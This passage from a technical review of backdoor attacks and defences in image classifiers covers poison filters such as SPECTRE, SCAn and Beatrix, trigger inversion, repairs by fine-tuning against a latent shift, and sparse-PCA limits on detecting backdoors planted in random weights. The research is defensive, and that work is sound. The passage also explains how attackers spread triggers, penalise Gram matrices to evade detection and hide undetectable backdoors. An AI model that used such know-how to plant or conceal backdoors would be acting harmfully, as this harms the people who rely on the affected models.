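|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| With 5% triggered | 1.9 | 0.195 |
| With 5% triggered, after whitening by the clean covariance | 1 | 1.95 |

The trigger almost doubles the variance along the "apart" direction, but spectral signatures would score images along the "together" direction, where clean and triggered images have the same distribution. Whitening by the clean covariance rescales the features so that clean images have a variance of 1 in both directions. The trigger's added variance then makes "apart" the direction with the largest variance.

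The effect accumulates over many channels. Suppose 512 channels form 256 such pairs, and the trigger raises one channel of each pair by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers the other by the same amount. The whole shift has length 2.3 before whitening and 7.2 after it. If the trigger instead moved both channels of each pair by 0.1 in the same direction, the whitened length would be only 1.6. That shift would be almost undetectable, but it would also be too short to change most predictions, because an effective shift in the Gaussian model needs a whitened length of about 4.65.

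### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

However, the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whitening with the mixture's own covariance gives both directions in the example a variance of 1, which removes the excess variance that would have revealed the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of images can distort the estimated mean and covariance.

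The number of images needed for reliable robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. In the SPECTRE experiments, the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had about 5,000 images, which is far too few. SPECTRE therefore starts by keeping only the $k$ directions of greatest variance. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data, whitens the data and scores each image.

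SPECTRE scores an image by adding up its squared positions along all $k$ directions, giving more weight to directions with more variance. In the setting that Hayase and colleagues used, the top direction counts about 55 times as much as one with the normal variance of 1. The score is a compromise between two simpler ones. An image's squared distance from the centre dilutes the signal from a trigger that occupies one direction among many, while its position along the top direction alone misses poison that occupies several.

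The table compares SPECTRE with spectral signatures and a two-means clustering defence on CIFAR-10, giving the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after filtering and retraining. The clustering defence was told which of its two clusters to remove images from. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image has one of three coloured pixels, and test images have all three.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
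|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6 | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.0 |

Spectral signatures failed here with 250 poisoned images, though Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with that number. The triggers and classes differed, and the method may have been close to its limit in both studies. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that clean and poisoned features separate poorly in the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10.

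With 125 poisoned images, filtering raised the attack success rate. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean images, but removing about 190 images from a class of 5,000 hardly changes the share of poisoned images. Differences between training runs may account for much of the rise.

SPECTRE removed 123 of the 125 poisoned images in the three-pixel attack when it used the robust estimate for whitening. It removed 37 with ordinary whitening and none without whitening.

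Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE works with directions of variance at every step, so it doesn't matter how many channels share the shift. But its first step can discard the trigger. With $k$ fixed at 20, it removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in its worst case. With $k$ at 100, the average was 86.8% and the worst case 4%, because clean images vary less regularly along the weaker directions and distort the estimate. Hayase and colleagues therefore had the method try many values of $k$. For each value, it removes the suspicious images, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the remaining images, and averages the scores of all the images, including the removed ones. It keeps the $k$ with the highest average, because poison that was correctly removed then gets high scores. This raised the average share of poison removed to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

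*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE less dependable. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a small synthetic one, and the attacker plants the backdoor during the compression. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images from the clean ones on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%. This may be partly because a covariance is hard to estimate from a small set.

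### One group or two

Tang and colleagues instead estimated the clean covariance from a small set of clean images from all classes. Their method, SCAn, assumes that each representation is the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image of a class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting, whose distribution is the same in all classes. The small set is therefore enough to estimate the variation that any one class should show.

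For each class, SCAn divides the images into two groups at random. It then repeatedly computes the groups' averages, finds the direction that best separates them given the normal variation, and reassigns each image by its position along that direction. A likelihood ratio measures how much better two groups fit the class than one does. SCAn flags a class whose ratio is far above the median for all classes.

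Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, showed that for a poisoned class this ratio reduces to

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{N}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned images, $N$ is their sum, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their averages, and $S$ is the covariance of the normal variation. The second factor is the squared length of the shift after whitening. SCAn is therefore close to running two-means clustering on whitened data, and it is just as indifferent to spreading.

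SCAn also has the same weakness when few images are poisoned. With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 and a whitened shift of length 8, the ratio is 15,200. Splitting 5,000 clean images in half gives a ratio of about 3,200, so every clean class reaches at least that. With 25 poisoned images, separating them correctly would give only about 1,600, so SCAn would split the clean images in half instead.

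In the original tests, SCAn detected the source-specific attack that had defeated activation clustering. When it detected 95% of poisoned classes, its false-alarm rate was 0.15% on traffic signs and zero on CIFAR-10. The attacks were large, with 800 mislabelled images on traffic signs and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues estimate that when images arrive one at a time, SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise more.

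The assumption of equal variation suits faces and road signs better than everyday objects, since birds and lorries are unlikely to vary in the same way. Ma and colleagues also found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a bell curve.

### Products of channels

Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to detect triggers that differ from image to image. Such triggers need not shift the features in a common direction, which weakens every method that relies on finding two separate averages. Beatrix tests each image using its Gram matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the product of two channels' values, summed over all positions, so it is large when both channels are active in the same places.

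Suppose two channels both have the values 2, 0, 2, 0 at four positions. Their entry is 8. If a trigger changes the second channel to 0, 2, 0, 2, the entry drops to 0. Each channel's product with itself is still 8 and its mean is still 1, so the latent representation after pooling does not change.

Beatrix also computes matrices from powers of the channel values, which emphasise strong activations. Using about 30 clean images per class, the defender calculates each matrix entry's median and median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. An entry counts as normal if it lies within 10 MADs of the median. An image's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside these limits. Beatrix then decides which classes are infected by comparing the flagged and unflagged images of each class with a test that assumes no particular distribution.

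The limits apply to one entry at a time, so Beatrix, unlike the other methods, can lose power when an attacker spreads the shift. For normally distributed data, 10 MADs are about 6.7 standard deviations. Suppose there are 512 independent channels, each reduced to a single number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. A shift of eight standard deviations in one channel moves that channel's square by about 14 of the square's own standard deviations, well outside the limits. If a shift of the same length is spread equally across all 512 channels, each product of two channels moves by only about half a standard deviation. The change would be detectable from the matrix's 131,328 distinct entries together, but Beatrix sets every deviation within the limits to zero before averaging.

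Beatrix did well against attacks whose effects were probably spread across many channels. The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, for three methods of identifying infected classes, with triggers that are the same in every image and triggers that vary. A high F1 score means that a method finds most infected classes and raises few false alarms.

| Method | Traffic signs: fixed trigger | Traffic signs: varying trigger | CIFAR-10: fixed trigger | CIFAR-10: varying trigger |
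|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| SCAn | 96.2 | 36.9 | 91.4 | 47.1 |
| Beatrix | 96.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

Beatrix also caught 89.9% of images carrying WaNet's warping trigger, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean images. Even when real triggers change many channels, they evidently push some products far outside their usual range.

An attacker who controls training can reduce those changes. Ma and colleagues penalized the difference between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty cut detection to 51.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The ASR was 94.6%, and clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points lower than without the penalty. A stronger penalty cut detection to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which users would notice. An attacker who can only poison the training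 data cannot add this penalty.

### Few poisoned images and blended features

In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues still described spectral and activation filters as effective against many patch triggers with false labels. This assessment agrees with the early tests, which mostly used hundreds of poisoned images in one class. But it is a poor guide to how the filters perform against attacks that use fewer images or blend the features of poisoned images with those of clean ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Adap-Blend used 150 mislabelled images and largely evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE.

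Newer attacks need far fewer images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set, and reached an ASR of up to 95.7%. They report that none of the 19 defences they tested consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

Twenty images are 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class. With 512 channels and unit noise, the trigger's direction would exceed the principal-component threshold only if the shift were longer than about 9 standard deviations, roughly twice the 4.65 needed for an effective trigger. Tran and colleagues' guarantee would require a shift of almost 39 standard deviations. A trigger can therefore work well and still add too little variance for these methods to find its direction, whether it shifts one channel or all of them.

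Yang and colleagues designed their trigger by looking for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the same formula that makes whitening useful to a defender. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels in natural photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates between them stands out most from natural variation, just as (1, −1) did in the two-channel example. They reason that a network can learn such a distinctive pattern from few examples. The same property might help a defender who whitens the pixels themselves, although the design assumes a simple model of neighbouring pixels that natural images only roughly follow.

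Beatrix may work better at low poisoning rates, because it compares each image with clean ones and doesn't rely on having enough poisoned images to reveal a direction that separates them. The published results don't show whether it does, because Ma and colleagues put triggers on 10% of the training images for their main backdoors.

There is only indirect evidence on how well joint tests detect Grond, the attack built to use channels evenly. The only training-set filter Xu and colleagues ran against it was CT, which does not examine latent representations. Tajalli and colleagues' measurements of how distinct Grond's triggered images were suggest that a joint test would have a good chance of finding them at 5% poisoning but would probably miss most of them at 0.3%.

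## Finding and removing a spread backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished network has no training set to filter, but can search for a change that would activate a backdoor. This approach is called trigger inversion. Early methods search for a change to the input image, while later methods search for a change to the network's features.

### From image patches to feature masks

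Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends clean pictures to a given class. As Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *BAN*, the defender takes each class $t$ in turn and minimises

$$L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lvert m\rvert .$$

The pattern $p$ replaces the pixels of picture $x$ where the mask $m$ is 1 and leaves the pixels unchanged where $m$ is 0. $L$ is the error in predicting class $t$, $|m|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $L$ and $|m|$.

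Most classes need a large mask because the pattern has to outweigh the object in the picture, but the target class of a patch backdoor needs a mask only about as large as the trigger. Suppose the masks for nine classes cover 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels, and the mask for the tenth covers 9. The median is 82.5 and the median distance from it is 7.5, so the small mask is almost ten times that distance below the median.

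This test measures the trigger's size in the picture, so a small patch should remain detectable however many channels respond to it. Neural Cleanse missed most Grond models, but that may be because Grond's trigger covers the whole picture rather than because the backdoor is spread across channels. A better test would be to run Neural Cleanse on models with a small BadNets patch implanted using Grond's spreading procedure. Grond's developers trained such models, but compared them with ordinary ones under a pruning defence.

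FeatureRE searches for the trigger in feature space, because an attack such as WaNet has no small patch to find. It relies on the observation that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. The backdoor need not be concentrated in a few channels, since a hyperplane can depend on all 512. However, the method requires triggered images to form a distinct group, so attacks that blend them into the target class should weaken it.

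BTI-DBF relies more directly on channels. It fits a mask $m$ that divides the latent representation $h$ into features that support the correct class $y$ and features that work against it. BAN, a detector that Xu and colleagues built on the same idea, minimises

$$L\big(g(m\odot h),\,y\big)-L\big(g((1-m)\odot h),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\lvert m\rvert ,$$

where $g$ is the final layer. BTI-DBF uses the same formula without the last term. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the supporting features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't need a separate search for each class.

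Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF can miss BadNets. They argue that without a penalty on its size, the mask fills with ones, which leaves no features on the backdoor side. The final layer then receives only zeros from that side, so with ten classes the second error is about $\ln 10$, or 2.3. A different mask can do better only if the channels it excludes push clean pictures strongly towards wrong classes. The search should therefore work when backdoor features are prominent, but not when they are faint.

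A channel mask also works poorly against an evenly spread shift. If the trigger acts through five of 512 channels, excluding those five removes its whole effect and less than 1% of the representation. If all 512 channels contribute equally, the mask must exclude about 461 to remove 90% of the effect, which also removes most of the information about the picture. The shift may still lie along a single direction, and a defender who knew that direction could remove it and keep the other 511 dimensions.

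BAN disturbs all the neurons at once, as Adversarial Neuron Pruning does, which makes a backdoored network assign many clean images to the target class. This effect varied considerably between runs, so BAN also fits the mask described above and passes only the excluded features to the final layer of the disturbed network. If the predictions then concentrate in one class, BAN flags the model. On average, it detected about 10% more backdoored models than BTI-DBF, and it ran 1.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 times as fast on 200 ImageNet classes.

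Disturbing all the neurons at once could activate a spread backdoor, because many small responses can add up. But the mask still relies on the assumption that the backdoor occupies separable channels. BAN predates Grond, and Grond's four developers had all worked on it, but they did not include it among the 17 defences they tested.

### The shortest shift into a class

Iwahana and colleagues look for a shift of the whole latent representation, with no mask and no trigger. For each class $k$ they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

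$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s_k)\ge 0$$

for every image $i$ and every other class $j$. The vectors $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The formula leaves out the layer's constants $b_j$, so it is slightly approximate.

This is a convex quadratic programme, meaning the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped and the constraints are linear. Standard software reliably finds its only minimum, which is not guaranteed when searching for a trigger among pictures.

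For each rival class $j$, only the image that is hardest to move matters, because a shift large enough for that image is large enough for the rest. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 constraints to nine. The solution has the form

$$s_k=\sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j\,(w_k-w_j),\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0 ,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is zero for any rival class that the shift beats with room to spare. With only two classes, it reduces to the shortest effective shift in the Gaussian model, $(m/|w|^2)\,w$, where $m$ is now the largest margin among the clean images.

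Iwahana and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the weight differences are linearly independent and there are more channels than rival classes. A ResNet-18 with 512 channels meets the second condition on Tiny ImageNet, which has 199 rival classes, but not on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The method might still work on the full ImageNet because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

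To check whether $s_k$ resembles a real trigger's effect, the researchers compared its entries for the target class with the trigger-activated change (TAC) in each channel. They averaged the signed changes, so their TAC is the mean trigger shift, including its direction. The entries and TAC were strongly correlated on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the channels with the largest entries in $s_k$ matched the highest-TAC channels consistently well, which none of the older scores did.

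Their explanation is that triggers are small, so the latent shift must be small too, but a network can amplify a small change. DFBA's small patch, for example, produces a far higher TAC than any ordinary attack. A likelier reason is that training on triggered images increases the target class's weights in the channels those images activate. The solution $s_k$ consists entirely of weight differences, so it would show the same pattern. With ten classes, it combines only nine of these difference vectors, and it cannot reproduce any part of the trigger shift that leaves the class scores unchanged.

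### Flagging the class that is too close

Backdoor training tends to move the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, which shortens $s_k$ for that class. Iwahana and colleagues score each class by subtracting the mean length over all classes from $s_k$ and dividing by the standard deviation. They flag a class if its score is below a threshold. The table shows the lowest score in each network. Trojan is another attack that stamps a small picture on the image.

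| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
| BadNets | −2.35 | −2.77 | −6.39 |
| Trojan | −2.50 | −2.66 | −4.98 |
| Blend | −2.60 | −2.99 | −5.36 |
| WaNet | −2.91 | −3.88 | −6.43 |
| IAD | −2.92 | −4.65 | −6.85 |
| LIRA | −2.62 | −2.86 | −4.18 |
| Threshold | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

The true target class had the lowest score in all 18 backdoored networks, and no clean network crossed its threshold. The separation is widest on Tiny ImageNet, where 200 classes give a good estimate of what scores are normal.

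On CIFAR-10 the evidence is weaker. If the ten lengths in a clean network followed a bell curve, the lowest score would fall below −2.0 about 18% of the time and below BadNets' −2.35 about 4% of the time. Real clean networks may produce such low scores less often. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, a bell curve would put the lowest score at about −2.2 on average, but the clean network's was −1.52. One clean network per dataset is too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

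The test also assumes a single target class. With ten classes, no score can be lower than −3, and if two classes have equally short shifts, neither can score below −2.0. An attacker with two target classes could therefore keep both scores at the CIFAR-10 threshold, however short the shifts are. Iwahana and colleagues leave multiple target classes to future work.

Once they have flagged a class $p$, they fine-tune the network to minimise

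$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,L\big(g(h+s_p),\,y\big).$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second trains the network to give the correct answer even after the shift towards the flagged class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 2.43%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. BadNets was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 10.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell to 0.4% and accuracy fell by about three points.

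### Why this method should tolerate spreading

The length of $s_k$ does not depend on how many channels it involves. Suppose one network gives the target class a weight advantage of 4 in a single channel, and another gives it an advantage of $4/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.18, in each of 512 channels. Closing a gap of 8 points takes a shift of length 2 in both. The defender would therefore compute the same score for the target class in both networks, although a channel-wise test would find an obvious outlier in the first and nothing in the second.

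Some evidence suggests that a spread backdoor still causes a substantial, detectable shift in a model's representations. Tajalli and colleagues measured the distance between clean and triggered representations along directions that distinguish the classes. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the distance was 1.82 for Grond and 2.01 for BadNets. With 0.3% poisoned, the difference between the two attacks was larger, at 1.65 for Grond and 2.54 for BadNets.

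However, the flag depends on how close the target class is compared with the other classes, and an attacker might be able to keep that relative distance normal. Grond's trigger imitates features of birds. If the network classifies the trigger as a bird through much the same computation it uses for real birds, training doesn't need to move the boundary as far, and $s_k$ for birds might be no shorter than in a clean network.

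A model might still be repairable if detection fails to flag the target class. Iwahana and colleagues also tried fine-tuning against the shift of a randomly chosen class at each step. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 4.7%, about two points higher than when the target was flagged, and accuracy was 90.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was 3.9%, but accuracy dropped to 53.8%, five points lower than when the target was flagged.

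None of the six attacks they tested deliberately spreads its effect over the channels. They cite Grond as an example of an attack that hides inside the network, but they did not test their method on it. The argument that the method tolerates spreading therefore rests on the geometry.

### Repairs that change every channel

A backdoor causes hardly any error on clean images, so ordinary fine-tuning on those images does little to remove it. Several methods therefore change the fine-tuning objective.

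FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the error low even after a small disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+e).$$

At each step, the defender finds the small weight change $e$ that raises the error most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. In FT-SAM, this procedure corrects the unusually large weights that many backdoors rely on.

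Adversarial unlearning alters the input images. In I-BAU, the defender searches for changes that mislead the network, then trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) also uses such changes to unlearn backdoor features. Feature-shift tuning (FST) fine-tunes the network to differ from the original, on the assumption that this separates the backdoor's features from those of the clean task.

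The next table shows the average ASR and clean accuracy, in percent, in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on six attacks.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 / 93.7 | 99.0 / 94.2 | 99.5 / 92.2 |
| FT-SAM | 2.0 / 92.9 | 34.1 / 94.6 | 6.5 / 90.3 |
| SAU | 1.1 / 90.0 | 0.1 / 92.9 | 2.6 / 88.2 |
| FST | 39.9 / 93.4 | 35.5 / 89.7 | 21.5 / 91.6 |
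| Reconstructed shift | 2.4 / 92.2 | 2.4 / 93.9 | 1.7 / 89.4 |

The new method is not clearly the best in every column. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FT-SAM achieved a lower ASR and higher accuracy than the new method. On GTSRB, FT-SAM failed completely against BadNets, while SAU removed every backdoor but lowered accuracy by slightly more than one point. The main advantage of the reconstructed shift is consistency, since its average ASR was below 3% in every setting.

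Pruning deletes a limited number of channels and leaves the rest unchanged, while fine-tuning can adjust all of them. Grond's developers suggest this is why fine-tuning generally worked better in their tests. In the earlier example, 500 channels each contribute 0.02 points to the target class's gain of 10. Deleting 30 channels removes only 0.6 points, but reducing every channel's contribution by 60% removes 6 points.

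Iwahana and colleagues compared pruning with fine-tuning against the shift, using the same estimate of the shift for both. Pruning a fifth of the channels left BadNets with an ASR of 37.7% on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images brought it back to 100%. On GTSRB, the same fine-tuning raised the ASR from 0.3% to 98.8%. Enough of the trigger's effect had apparently survived in the remaining channels for fine-tuning to restore it. But on Tiny ImageNet, pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average ASR to 0.2%, slightly below the 0.4% from fine-tuning against the shift.

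Fine-tuning can also do worse than pruning. In the Grond study, pruning nearly removed the single-channel backdoor DFBA, but two fine-tuning methods, I-BAU and FST, left its attack success rate at 100% and 57.6% respectively. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker built the backdoor has reason to try both pruning and fine-tuning.

The supply of clean images limits all these methods. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that fine-tuning must eventually succeed, because with enough training it amounts to retraining the network. But a defender with a few hundred images cannot retrain an accurate network. When Iwahana and colleagues used only 1% of the GTSRB training set, their repair reduced the ASR to zero but cut accuracy from 94.2% to 70.2%.

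### Repairs tested on deliberately spread backdoors

Grond kept an ASR of about 80% or more under all five fine-tuning repairs on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. Other triggers implanted with the same spreading procedure gave quite different results. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for five such backdoors on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger and target class | Labels of poisoned images | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
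|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different faint perturbation for each image | Correct | 69.3 | 46.6 | 24.6 |
| Small picture of a car, target "car" | Correct | 74.6 | 70.7 | 9.4 |
| Small picture of a car, target "aeroplane" | Correct | 94.4 | 93.5 | 31.4 |
| Small picture of a car, target "car" | False | 100 | 100 | 12.2 |
| Small picture of a car, target "aeroplane" | False | 100 | 100 | 7.4 |

FT-SAM removed most of the backdoor's effect in every case and kept clean accuracy above 90%, while CLP did little to weaken the four car backdoors. Spreading alone evidently does not protect a backdoor from a repair that adjusts every channel.

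The team that built the attack ran all of these tests. Later work has mostly used other attacks. For their review of defences, Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments on BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, none of which deliberately spreads its effect over the channels. They found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet.

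### Whether a repaired network is safe

All the repair results above measure the ASR of the attacker's original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, asked whether other triggers still work after the original fails. A network maps many images to similar representations, so several image patterns may produce the same latent shift.

They first computed the average trigger shift in a BadNets network and moved the representations of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to almost 100% at the full distance. Moving along a single direction was therefore enough to activate the backdoor, whatever the image showed.

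They then searched for faint changes to each picture that would make the network predict the target class and move the picture's representation along that direction. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the original and alternative triggers on repaired ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. NAD, or Neural Attention Distillation, fine-tunes the suspect network to match a clean network's attention maps.

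| Backdoor | After BAN's repair: original | After BAN's repair: alternative | After NAD: original | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| IAD | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In most cases, the original triggers worked about as often as chance, but alternative triggers usually succeeded. The alternatives often still worked even when a defender knew the exact trigger and trained the network to ignore it.

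Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives these repairs. The results could also have a simpler explanation, because faint changes tailored to one picture can mislead ordinary networks too. The researchers did not run their search on networks that had never contained a backdoor, and only checked that the original triggers failed there. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, a standard search that ignored the backdoor's direction succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four attacks. The paper also gives two limits on the size of the changes, one four times the other, and is unclear about which applies to the repaired networks.

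When the researchers searched for changes that would cause any error, the target class was among the least common results, so for most images the backdoor was not the easiest way to mislead the network. This is consistent with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the target class is unusually close, because they measured a single shift that has to work for every image, while the nearest wrong class varies from image to image.

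Running the same search on clean networks, with the same limit on the changes, would show how much of the 63% to 87% success comes from a surviving backdoor. The study did not include a deliberately spread backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues' repair acts on the latent shift, where Abad and colleagues say a defence should act, but its reported success rates also cover only the original triggers.

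## Limits on detecting hidden directions

A joint test can detect a spread trigger shift if the defender knows its direction or has enough triggered images to estimate it. Someone who downloads a model has neither the direction nor the images, and can only look for signs of the direction in the weights. Theorists have studied when an attacker can hide a direction in the weights so well that no practical test will find it. Their results build on a statistical problem called sparse principal component detection.

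### Extra variance along an unknown direction

Suppose a defender has $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, for example columns of weights. In the clean case, every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. In the other case, the vectors also have extra variance $\theta$, called a spike, along an unknown direction $v$ of length 1 that uses only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates. The defender has to decide between

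$$N(0,I_d)\quad\text{and}\quad N(0,\,I_d+\theta\,vv^{\top}).$$

A hidden direction is easy to detect when it uses only one coordinate or all $d$ equally, as was also true for an unlabelled mixture of clean and triggered images. In the first case, $k=1$, the defender only has to check the variance of each coordinate. In the second, ordinary principal component analysis detects the direction once $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$.

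When the direction is neither very sparse nor dense, neither checking variances nor principal component analysis makes full use of the data. If the direction has $k$ equal nonzero entries, a spike of size $\theta$ raises each of the $k$ corresponding variances by $\theta/k$, while the largest chance deviation among $d$ variances is of order $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$. Checking variances therefore requires a spike of about $k\sqrt{\ln d/n}$. Principal component analysis requires $\sqrt{d/n}$ for every $k$, because it doesn't use the fact that most entries are zero. A defender with unlimited time could try every set of $k$ coordinates and detect much weaker spikes. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) puts the limit for any method at about $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$.

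The table compares how large a spike each method needs when there are as many vectors as coordinates. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures are rough.

| Coordinates $d$ | Used by the direction, $k$ | Trying every set | Checking each variance | Principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 512 | 22 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
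| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.7 | 1 |

When $k$ is near $\sqrt d$, which is about 23 for 512 coordinates, the two fast methods miss some spikes that are detectable in principle. For example, neither would detect a spike of 0.3 along 1,000 of a million coordinates. According to *Sparse PCA* (2020), covariance thresholding, a more elaborate method, gains only a logarithmic factor over checking variances. For $k$ up to about $\sqrt d$, the best known efficient methods need a spike of about $k/\sqrt n$, and theorists generally assume that no efficient method can do better.

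Trying every set of 22 coordinates out of 512 would require checking about $2\times10^{38}$ sets. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, describe a compromise that searches smaller sets and extends the best ones. By their formula, finding a spike half as strong as principal component analysis needs would require searching sets of about four coordinates. There are 2.8 billion such sets, which a computer can check. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors that matter at this size, so this is only an indication. But the hardness results describe what happens as $d$ grows, so they don't guarantee that searching 512 channels is infeasible.

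Nobody has proved that the gap between slow and fast methods is real. The main evidence is a link to planted clique, a problem about networks of acquaintances. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 40 members. If all the members of some larger group are then introduced to one another, a slow search can detect the change once the group is somewhat larger than 40, but no known efficient method works when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000.

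Berthet and Rigollet (2013) showed in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* that an efficient detector for weak sparse components would solve planted clique problems that researchers believe to be hard. Brennan and Bresler extended this to the Gaussian model above. They convert the graph of acquaintances into a covariance matrix, so that the planted group becomes a block of coordinates that vary together. For very small $k$, their result holds even if there is a better method for planted clique, as long as that method still fails on sufficiently small groups.

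### A backdoor in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used the difficulty of detecting hidden directions to hide a backdoor. One of their constructions is a network with a single hidden layer of features $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot x)$, which outputs yes if the average feature exceeds a threshold. An honest developer draws the weights $g_i$ from $N(0,I_d)$ and never trains them. The attacker draws them from $N(0,I_d+\theta ss^{\top})$, where $s$ is a secret sparse direction, and triggers the backdoor by adding $\lambda s$ to the input.

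The trigger works because the attacker's weights vary more along $s$. If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Take an input of length 1 at right angles to $s$, with $\theta=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$. The trigger raises the variance from 1 to $1+9\times1.5=14.5$ and the average feature from 0.40 to 1.52. In a clean network, the same change would still raise the average to 1.26, because the input is longer. In this example, the backdoor makes a difference only if the threshold lies between 1.26 and 1.52.

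Distinguishing the attacker's weights from clean ones is the sparse component problem, with one vector per feature. A defender who has every weight and all the training data may still have no efficient way to do this.

However, the problem is hard for a narrower range of settings than Goldwasser and colleagues state. When the numbers of features and inputs are within a constant factor of each other, they allow any constant spike strength $\theta$ and any number of spiked coordinates $k$ up to $\sqrt d$. Ding and colleagues explain that efficient methods can detect a spike of constant strength when $k$ is that small. With a million inputs and a million features, a spike of 0.5 along 50 coordinates would raise the variance of each coordinate by 0.01, about seven standard errors. To avoid detection, the attacker has to weaken the spike as the network grows, which requires a larger trigger.

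The construction also has practical limits. The most important is that the proof requires a known distribution for honest weights, and nobody knows the distribution that training produces. In addition, anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference as a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training.

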